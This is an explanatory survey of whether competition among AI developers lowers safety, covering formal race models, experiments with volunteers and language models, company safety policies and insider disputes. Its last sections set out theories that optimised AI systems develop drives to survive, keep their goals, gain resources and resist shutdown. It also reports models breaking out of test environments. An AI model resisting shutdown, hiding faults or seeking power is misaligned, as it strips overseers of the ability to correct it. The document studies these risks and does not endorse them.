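Gan's model covers the period from an AI that can automate the engineering side of machine learning to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. At full speed, they use half of their computing power for this, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements.

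The hazard rate is the chance per month that disaster happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. The sum of these monthly rates is the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). An *H* of 1.39 gives the 75% probability. Safety researchers keep learning, so a slower company reaches each level of capability with more knowledge of how to make it safe. A month of delay can therefore reduce the hazard, and the question is how large the reduction must be before a company will accept the delay.

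If one rule bound all three companies, they would accept another month whenever it cut the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing company wants a cut of about 8.3 points, which has three parts:

- 0.25 points come from discounting, since profits that arrive a month later are worth a little less.
- 0.5 points come from shared hazard. A catastrophe would destroy all three companies' stakes, but each company counts only its own, so it demands three times the reduction that the group would.
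- 7.5 points come from the contest. Every month of head start improves a company's odds of winning the prize against each rival by about 8%, and a year's head start multiplies them by 2.5.

The contest is by far the largest part. Removing it, or removing the shared-hazard problem, would change the race a great deal:

| | Share of computing spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
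|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the hazard its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest's share of the 69-point gap between the race and the common rule depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 63 points, or 91% of the gap. If companies already count all the hazard their research adds, removing the contest closes only the remaining 27 points, or 39%. The two shares average 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and shared hazard becomes the larger cause.

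Gan assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability, and then sets the strength of the contest so that this is their best choice. The 7.5 points therefore represent whatever discounting and shared hazard can't explain, and don't measure how much companies care about winning. But a company might also race because its leaders think the danger is small. In the model, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, discounting and shared hazard are enough to make companies race at least this hard, even without a contest. A company whose executives share David Sacks's view of the danger would behave like that, and evidence of danger might slow it down where a better prize structure wouldn't.

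The companies in this model also never cut their safety research, which stays at 5% of computing power, so the model explains why they hurry but not why they would skimp on safety. When Gan makes every company devote 25% of its computing power to safety, the companies respond to the lower danger by racing faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance is about 4%.

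If every company published each capability finding immediately, open publication would slow the race as much as a common rule would. No company could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each company's research would also move all of them forward together, so each would take the whole hazard into account. Real open-weight releases are far from this ideal because they arrive late, companies keep much of their research secret, and foreign rivals can read whatever is published.

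### Do more competitors make it worse?

Adding competitors raises the risk in most of these models. In Gan's main example, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Han and colleagues find that when more teams compete in a short race, teams are careless across a wider range of risks, because it takes only one careless team to win.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds limited resources, which firms divide between speed and safety. When a fixed stock of resources is split among more firms, a larger share of the total goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they go on racing even though each expects building artificial general intelligence to leave it worse off.

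An invented example shows how that can be rational. Suppose the winner gains 10 if all goes well, the other firms gain nothing, and there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm 20. The winner can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, which is −2, but a firm that drops out while a rival goes ahead can expect −8. Every firm would prefer that nobody built the system, but would rather build it than have a rival do so. Dziuda explains the firms' reasoning similarly in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work. That account also suggests why executives who warn about AI keep building it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

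Giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings artificial general intelligence sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make the result safer, because the firms spend part of the extra on safety. Above the critical number of firms, the effect on safety reverses. Restricting chips could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how many firms are racing.

But more competitors don't always mean more danger. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, if each team knows only its own capability and the capability range is wide, a large field makes a weak and reckless winner less likely. With an enmity of 0.5 and a range of 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) finds that adding a second competitor creates the danger, while further competitors reduce recklessness. Polborn is also one of the three economists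 who found the opposite a year later, so the conflicting results come from differences between the models.

Gan's result depends partly on how Gan counts hazard. In the main example, adding a company doesn't raise the industry's total hazard if every company keeps the same research share. If each company instead brings its own hazard, adding companies can lead each one to do less capability research, but total risk still rises in every case Gan tries, up to five companies.

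If having more developers makes AI less safe, the natural remedy is to merge them, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging this. But mergers look better in the models than they would be in practice, because none of the models includes the harm of one company holding all the power. A merger could reduce the chance of an accident while bringing about another kind of lock-in.

One company could also commit itself to caution and hope that others follow. According to UChicago Harris, rivals in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues should slow down in response, and everyone may end up better off. Gan's model is less encouraging. If one of three companies cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common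 rule achieves. If the prize were smaller compared with what each company keeps anyway, a modest cut by one company could prompt its rivals to speed up.

### When going faster lowers the total risk

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose *Situational Awareness* made the case for staying ahead, argue that speed can be the safer choice, unlike in the models discussed so far. They study the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, not the chance that it happens this year.

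If the hazard rate depends only on the current level of technology, and civilisation passes through each level once, the cumulative hazard at each level is its hazard rate multiplied by the time spent there. If a dangerous stage carries a hazard of 2% a year and lasts 50 years, the cumulative hazard is 1 and the chance of catastrophe is 63%. Moving through the stage twice as fast halves the cumulative hazard and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 39%. Stopping at any level that still carries some hazard makes catastrophe certain in the end. If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed, so going faster does not reduce the chance of long-run survival.

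Their argument is stronger when wealth is taken into account, because a richer society has more to lose and can more easily give up some consumption to protect itself. The hazard may therefore rise and then fall as technology advances, even if each new technology is more dangerous than the last. In that case, faster growth brings the safer period sooner.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this danger state risk, because it comes from being in a certain state of technology. Transition risk comes from each new step. If reaching safety takes ten experiments and each has a 5% chance of ending in disaster, the total transition risk is about 40% whether they take ten years or a hundred. Going faster raises that risk only if running experiments close together makes each one more dangerous. In that case, the safest rate of growth may be limited, but it is still above zero as long as there is any state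 risk, according to a passage from the revised paper in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in that revision that the safest rate is typically positive and "may easily be high".

This argument applies only if all technology, including safety, speeds up together, so it doesn't show that an AI race is safe. A race might speed up only the dangerous part. In an example from the 2024 paper, the hazard is the level of technology, (1 + *t*)^*k*, multiplied by a factor (1 + *t*)^−2 for safety measures that improve only with the passage of time, *t*. If *k* is 0.5, the cumulative hazard over all future time is 2, and civilisation has about a 14% chance of surviving. If technology speeds up so that *k* is 1.5 while safety measures keep their old pace, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the probability of survival is zero.

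Gan takes the division of risk from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, as the companion paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) acknowledges, but still finds racing dangerous. The results differ because safety researchers in Gan's model learn at a steady rate per month, however fast capability grows. When Gan sets that learning to zero, delay only prolongs exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow the companies down. So under these models, slowing down helps if safety work needs time and hurts if it doesn't. Amodei's case for a slower pace assumes that safety work needs time.

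### Which results survive a change of assumptions

The models differ in what winning brings, what developers choose and who suffers if things go wrong.

| Model | What winning brings | What developers choose | Who suffers a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | One prize, for the best score | Safety, once | Everyone |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | One prize, partly by luck | Safety, once | Everyone |
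| Han and colleagues | A final prize, plus income in each round | Safe or unsafe, by copying others | The careless developer, or all developers |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | A very large prize for being first | How to divide resources between speed and safety | Everyone |
| Gan | A prize, plus value that every company keeps | Speed, once, with safety fixed | Every company |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Nothing, as there is no race | How much consumption to give up for safety | Everyone |

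In every model with a race, developers take less care or move faster when arriving first is worth more. Higher enmity, a more sensitive contest or a nearer prize has the same effect, and a more decisive race usually does too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a moratorium, also makes the winner's advantage one of its main variables. The result holds whether developers calculate their best move or imitate others, and whether a disaster ruins one of them or all of them. It is the best-supported answer that theory gives on whether competition lowers safety, but the pressure is weak if arriving first brings little.

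Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that condition when they say the AI race has no finish line. Replacing a single prize with steady income does help in the model by Han and colleagues, where cautious behavior becomes dominant in a long race. But it isn't always enough. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a race with no finish line, in which companies earn profits throughout. Those profits rise with a company's own technology and fall with its rivals'. When the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, the companies face a stag hunt, in which each would stop if the others did and would continue if they didn't.

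In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its level of safety once, whereas real developers can become more careful as the danger gets closer. Developers who choose repeatedly can also respond to what their rivals do, and knowing about rivals' capabilities may then make the race safer instead of more dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep pacing themselves. Secrecy can thus help when rivals will never cooperate but do harm when they might, and the claim that knowledge makes a race more dangerous shouldn't guide policy without some idea of which case applies.

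In Han and colleagues' model of a short race, carelessness spreads even when developers face a personal risk of ruin as high as 78%, because a large enough prize outweighs even a probable loss. When others share the damage, each developer also ignores the harm its speed does to them. Liability law could make developers account for that harm, but it would not reduce the prize or the pressure to reach it first.

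## Does competition lower safety? Experiments and the companies' record

In the formal models, developers take less care when being first is worth more. Real people might behave differently, so researchers have turned one of the models into a game played first by volunteers and then by language models. The AI companies' policies and conduct are also evidence, although competition is rarely the only possible explanation for them.

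### Volunteers in a race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published the experiment with volunteers in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Each participant ran an imaginary technology company and competed with one other person. In every round, both chose between Safe and Unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a company forward one step, while Unsafe development moved it 1.5 steps and paid more straight away.

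| Payment for the round | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew which would be the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback.

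The next table works out what players would earn on average if they made the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Always Unsafe, against Safe | Always Safe, against Unsafe | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10%, Unsafe earns the most whatever the rival does, and two careless players do slightly better than two careful ones. At 60% and 90%, players limited to these two strategies are in a stag hunt. Real players could also change their choice between rounds. When Fernández Domingos and Han add strategies that copy the rival's last choice, starting out careful is an equilibrium only at 90%.

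They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They registered their main predictions in advance so that they couldn't choose a hypothesis to fit the results. Their predictions included that people would be more careful at 90% risk than at 60%, and that people who took more risk in a separate gambling task would choose Unsafe more often. Both of these predictions failed. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and the gambling task didn't predict their choices.

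The researchers added the 10% group later, and it chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That fits the payoffs, but 69% of this group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

The finding in the title came from exploring the data afterwards. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by 34%. If a player who was level had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, a player one step behind would have a 57% chance. A rival gets one step ahead by choosing Unsafe two more times than the player.

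This effect is fragile. It loses statistical significance if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice of the race. It also reverses for players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, whose chance of choosing Unsafe again falls from 50% to 46% if they are a step behind. In a simpler analysis that ignores these distinctions, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything.

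Part of the effect may also come from the game's rules. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player too far behind to win could choose Unsafe and earn more in every round without risk. A real developer, however, can cause a disaster even when it trails its rivals.

Imitation was a stronger pattern. In the same analysis, a player's chance of choosing Unsafe rose from 50% to 65% if the rival had just chosen it. Some of this increase may arise because some pairs were more careless overall, rather than because players reacted to each other. When the researchers accounted for differences in carelessness between pairs, the link shrank by more than half and narrowly missed statistical significance.

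Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it cannot show whether competition made people choose Unsafe more often. Older experiments on contests provide better evidence, because some of them varied the competition itself. Fernández Domingos and Han cite several in which people took more risk when the winner got a larger share of the prize or when they had little chance of winning. The effect also depended on the players' gender and on whether they had won or lost before.

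### Language models in the same race

Companies already use AI to develop AI, and may come to rely on its advice about how fast to go. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, each against copies of itself. Han also worked on this study.

The models differed far more from one another than from the human average. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models from Google. The models also reacted differently to the risk of a setback. The table gives rates for whole races, but its human figures leave out the first round.

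| Share of Unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

GPT-5.4 nano's results in this table are close to people's, but the rival's previous choice, by far the best predictor of what people did next, was a poor predictor of what GPT-5.4 nano did. Claude Sonnet 5 resembled people in this respect, even though it chose Unsafe much less often.

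People also played in more varied ways. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns of play, and the volunteers showed all eleven. Every race by Claude Opus 5 and 93% of those by Claude Sonnet 5 followed one of two patterns, each of which began with both players choosing Safe.

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe nearly always at a maximum risk of 10% and almost never at 90%. Its overall rate of 33% implies that it also rarely chose Unsafe at 60%. This pattern is close to the best outcome for the two players together. But two copies of one model tend to make the same choice, so a copy that chooses Safe is less likely to face one that chooses Unsafe. The volunteers were playing strangers, as competing companies' models would be.

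A sentence in the prompt could affect the models' choices more than the race did. The researchers gave some models one of six descriptions of the executive in charge, ranging from very cautious to very fond of risk. The share of Unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the most risk-loving description than with the most cautious one. A company that tells its agents to be bold might therefore get carelessness even without a rival, and telling them to be cautious might prevent much of it in a race.

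It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. A model's answers can therefore look sensible even when it can't reliably work out the state of the race or the payoffs.

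For races with more than two players, the researchers used only the two small OpenAI models.

| Share of Unsafe choices | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Adding rivals did not steadily make either model more careless. But this is weak evidence about the effect of the number of competitors, because the payoffs changed too. Players share a fixed income each round, while choosing Safe always costs each of them 1. If everyone chooses Safe, each player therefore earns 0.33 per round in a race of three, earns nothing in a race of four and loses 0.2 in a race of five.

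When the prompt didn't describe the executive, GPT-5 nano seemed to take more risk when it was behind in these larger races, choosing Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt described an executive who liked risk, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last, probably because Unsafe choices move a player forward, so careless players end up in the lead. The same problem affects any study of real companies, since a developer may be ahead because it was careless earlier.

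### Role-played races

Both studies leave out governments, negotiation and theft, which role-played exercises can include. In Intelligence Rising, the best known of these exercises on AI, participants act as the leaders of AI companies and states over several imagined years. They choose what to research and which policies to adopt, and facilitators decide the results. In 2025 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues reviewed 43 games run over four years. They described races that destabilised the imagined world, international agreements that players reached but found hard to keep, and the importance of protecting AI systems from theft.

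Such games are good for discovering possibilities. A player may break an agreement in a way no modeller had thought of, or find that winning the race leaves a company at the mercy of its own government. Officials who take part can also learn how little time they might have in a crisis.

The games are poor evidence of how likely these outcomes are. The designers decide in advance how dangerous hurried AI will be, and the facilitators rule on individual events. Players are often already interested in AI risk, and they face no real consequences if they lose. If 30 of 43 games ended in disaster, that would mostly reflect the rules. The games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed also date from before AI did much of the work of building its successors. A fairer test of competition would run the same scenario with many groups, half of them without a rival.

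### What developers promise to do about careless rivals

The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and the safeguards they require. The companies also explain in them what they may do if a rival takes less care, and they revised those passages in 2025 and 2026.

Anthropic's original safety policy, adopted in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections that each required. The policy implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training" if it couldn't provide those protections in time, according to the text quoted by PC Gamer. From October 2024, Anthropic also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

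Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of the policy on 24 February 2026, dropping the promise to pause. One executive explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports. A company statement quoted by Firstpost cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet.

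The company also made a safety argument, quoted in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026). It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". On this view, a careful company does more good by staying near the front of the race than by dropping out.

According to TIME, the new policy commits Anthropic to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It also commits the company to a delay if its leaders believe both that Anthropic leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

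OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 safety framework that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The company must first confirm that the risks have really changed. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause soon after publication. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

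Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 is less specific. It recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, because they protect society only if every relevant developer adopts them, and says that the company's own adoption may depend on what others do. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both suggested early in 2026 that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

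All three companies therefore make some of their precautions depend on their rivals' precautions. In the model by Han and colleagues, this helps keep a long race safe but does little in a short one. If several companies adopt such clauses, and each promises only to stay more careful than its least careful rival, one reckless company can lower the standard for all of them.

The companies' stated reasons are the most direct evidence that competition affects safety policy, since Anthropic cited competition when it withdrew a promise. But a company has some interest in blaming its rivals, because pressure from them is easier to defend than a wish to sell more. Semafor reports that Anthropic also wanted more flexible responses than a single trigger for stopping, and Shapero reports that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for. A weaker promise also doesn't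 prove that the company then released a less safe model.

### Less time to test

Reports of how long companies test their models come closer to showing what the companies do. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but gave some testers less than a week with a later model, o3. OpenAI published its new framework within days of this report, and The Decoder mentioned the report in its coverage of the framework.

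Testing periods could get shorter because developers are racing or because testing has improved. OpenAI had moved towards automated tests, supplemented by deeper reviews. A week of automated testing may cover more than a month of work by hand, but it is less likely to find problems that skilled people notice only after weeks of use. Companies also release models more often now, so each may differ less from the one before and need less testing. Hours of testing and the number of serious faults found after release would be better evidence than the number of days.

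### What insiders have said

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention than the testing reports. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he said Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Coxon had done research at both companies over three years. He gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they would have vested, which makes it easier to believe that he was sincere.

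But his evidence is mainly a prediction. In the interview reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon, who had been at Anthropic for only four months, said he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pressing ahead. His testimony is useful for understanding how people in one company think about their rivals, but he didn't identify a test that the company skipped.

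The dispute at OpenAI is about specific events, but outsiders can't establish what happened. Around the start of October, the company dismissed two safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and a programme manager on the safety team, Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit it.

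OpenAI said the three researchers had broken its policies on sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). In a statement, the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

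Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that he lost his job because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of reading an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and its IT staff never removed it, though she had asked them to. Balesni believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model.

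Even if the researchers are right, the company's "near-term interests" may not refer to its race with other developers. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid embarrassment, protect trade secrets or reassure investors. If OpenAI is right, the dismissals were about confidentiality and are not evidence about safety.

The three wrote that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals was making colleagues afraid to speak, and that the company might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. Whoever is right about the dismissals, both effects would make it harder to find out whether competition was lowering safety.

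An earlier reorganisation at OpenAI is similarly ambiguous. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had divided the work of its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among existing teams. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI called this streamlining before a stock market listing. It denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for each risk reported to its head of safety. Companies may reorganise before a listing whether or not they have rivals.

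### Restraint in the middle of a race

Developers have also held back models they could have released. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking, and asked them to use it to secure their software. The company didn't offer a model of the same class for general use until 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. For about two months, it gave up sales of its most capable system while OpenAI and Google were competing for the same customers.

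That counts against the claim that competition always pushes developers to release whatever they have. It conflicts less with the formal models, in which a developer with a long lead can take more care. Epoch AI, a research organisation, judged that Anthropic's model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. Anthropic may therefore have had little reason to fear that a rival would overtake it in those two months. A better test would be whether a developer delays a model when a rival is about to start selling an equally good one.

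Caution can also help a company compete. The organisations that received Mythos Preview early were potential customers, and a reputation for care may help Anthropic sell to businesses. If so, the restricted release supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that markets reward some kinds of safety.

According to Huamani, OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some evaluations in the summer of 2026, after their models had broken out of test environments, while they added monitoring and safeguards. Anthropic later said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". But these pauses followed public incidents, and stopping some tests is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping development.

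### Telling competition apart from other causes

The effect of competition is hard to isolate, mainly because every leading developer has rivals, so there is no similar company without rivals to compare it with. Over the same years, models also became more capable, companies automated their testing, and Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares. More dangerous models give developers a reason to test for longer, so testing times could stay the same even if competition was pushing developers to shorten them.

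The available evidence is also selective. Unhappy employees speak to journalists more often than contented ones, and companies announce their restraint but not the safety work they skipped. Even honest accounts from employees and companies can therefore be misleading.

A laboratory experiment could solve part of the problem fairly cheaply. Researchers could randomly assign some volunteers to play Fernández Domingos and Han's game alone, with a prize for reaching a fixed target, and others to play against a rival. They could also give some players a random head start, which would show whether being behind causes carelessness. If people varied as much as they did in the original experiment, researchers would need about 360 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points. The group with rivals would need somewhat more, because paired players influence each other.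 Another version could make a setback hurt everyone, as an AI catastrophe would.

For real companies, the most useful record would show when testing of each major model began and ended, how many hours of work it took, which serious problems remained unresolved at release, and who decided to go ahead. Researchers could then look at what happened after a rival unexpectedly launched a model. The launch needs to be unexpected because a developer that sees one coming may start to hurry weeks earlier.

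Suppose a developer normally tests for 40 days but takes only 25 after a rival's surprise launch. Over the same period, a company that builds AI for weather forecasting, and so doesn't compete with that rival, cuts its testing from 40 days to 35. Better testing tools might explain the five days both companies saved, leaving about ten that the rival's launch could explain. One case would prove little, but comparing dozens of launches across several companies could show how large the effect usually is.

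Companies are unlikely to publish such records voluntarily while their rivals keep theirs secret. The outside evaluators that Amodei proposed placing inside the companies could collect the figures in a common format and release them without naming individual models. Employees would need to feel free to talk to the evaluators.

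## Does optimisation pressure give AI systems drives of their own?

Competition may change AI systems as well as the companies that build them. Developers strengthen whatever behaviour scores well in training, and customers keep the systems that serve them best. Training, selection and the market all exert optimisation pressure, a push towards whatever does best on some measure. Many people who worry about AI fear that enough of this pressure would give systems drives that nobody intended. A drive is a lasting tendency that a system shows across many tasks, such as keeping itself running or gaining resources, so a model that cheats on one kind of test does not necessarily have one.

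A developer hurried by competition can probably fix an ordinary fault once customers complain about it, but a system with a drive to protect itself might hide the problem or resist the repair.

### Why almost any goal could lead to the same means

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that an AI system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He expects such a robot to develop several drives if it is powerful enough.

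| Drive | Why it would help the robot play chess |
|---|---|
| Improving itself | Better software helps in every later game |
| Making its goals explicit | Later versions of the robot need to know what to aim for |
| Keeping its goals | A version that preferred draughts would play less chess |
| Protecting its measure of success | If it could just raise its count of wins, it would have no reason to play |
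| Staying switched on | A robot that is off plays no chess |
| Gaining resources | More computing power and energy allow more and better games |

The same reasons apply to a robot that proves theorems or makes paperclips. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", but he thinks careful design could prevent the harm.

Omohundro argues that markets and natural selection both put agents with inconsistent preferences at a disadvantage, and so push agents towards pursuing a consistent set of goals efficiently. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. A rival could charge it a small fee for each move and keep it travelling in circles until it ran out of money. An AI that can rewrite itself would also remove weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet.

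Even if that is right, a consistent agent need not be ambitious. It could consistently aim to finish the job it has been given and then stop. The philosopher Christian Tarsney also doubts that the threat of exploitation would turn every highly optimised agent into one that maximises a single measure of value.

Nick Bostrom made the argument more general in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very clever system need not have good aims. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means are useful for so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list of these means resembles Omohundro's: survival, keeping one's goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Together, the two theses suggest that people might be able to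 predict some alarming behaviour from an AI system without knowing its final goal.

### When a means becomes an end

Omohundro and Bostrom mostly describe instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve something else. The chess robot seeks electricity in order to play, and would ignore electricity that couldn't help it play. An agent pursues an intrinsic goal for its own sake, even when doing so serves no other goal.

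Training might turn a useful strategy into a drive of its own, because developers adjust a neural network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely rather than writing a goal into it. Suppose they train an agent on a thousand tasks and it always scores higher if it first obtains extra computing power. An agent that follows the rule "get computing power when it helps" will do exactly as well as one that follows the rule "get computing power". The developers can't tell from the scores which rule their agent has learned, and the second is simpler.

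Now suppose that extra computing power lowers the score in 50 of the thousand tasks. Training then favours the more careful rule, but the cruder one still gives the right answer 95% of the time. The developers might need many more such tasks to remove the cruder rule.

Something similar happened to people. Our ancestors did better if they ate sugar, because it gave them energy. We evolved to like sweetness itself, rather than to want energy and work out that sugar supplies it. So we enjoy sweet drinks even when they have no calories.

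An instrumental drive is easier to remove than an intrinsic one. If a system avoids shutdown only because shutdown would leave its work unfinished, it may stop resisting once another copy can take over the work. An intrinsic drive to survive would persist even then. It could also appear in a system too limited to reason that survival is useful, and it might pass to the next model if developers trained that model on the system's output.

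### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of Omohundro's argument into mathematics. It models the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a numerical reward, and an optimal agent acts to collect as much reward as possible.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it enters a single end state, called "off", and stays there for ever. If it goes right, it can choose among three other end states. The agent maximises only its long-run average reward, so what happens on the way doesn't matter. If the four rewards are drawn at random from the same range, each end state is equally likely to be the best. Three of the four are on the right, so an optimal agent goes right 75% of the time. With 99 end states on the right, it would go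 right 99% of the time.

The result doesn't depend on the range. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 7, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The highest reward falls on "off" in 6 of them and on one of the other three states in 18. Turner and colleagues' proof uses rearrangements like these. If the options on one side include a copy of those on the other, plus some extra ones, going to the larger side is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of any reward function as going to the smaller side.

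"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines an agent's power in a given state as roughly the best reward it could obtain from there, averaged over many reward functions. If the reward for each end state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent that can reach only one end state can expect 0.5, and an agent that can choose between two can expect 0.67. Keeping options open is therefore a way of seeking power under this definition.

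Turner and colleagues use Pac-Man as one example. If a ghost catches the player, the game is over, but a player who survives can still reach thousands of different situations. Most ways of assigning rewards to those situations therefore make it best not to die immediately. They conclude that reward-maximising agents would generally stop people from switching them off if they could.

The conclusion rests on several assumptions:

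- The agent always acts optimally, in a finite world that it can observe completely.
- Only the long-run average counts. If the agent cared only about its next step, and the rewards there were random too, it would be equally likely to go left or right.
- Being off is a single state that the agent can never leave.
- Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally.

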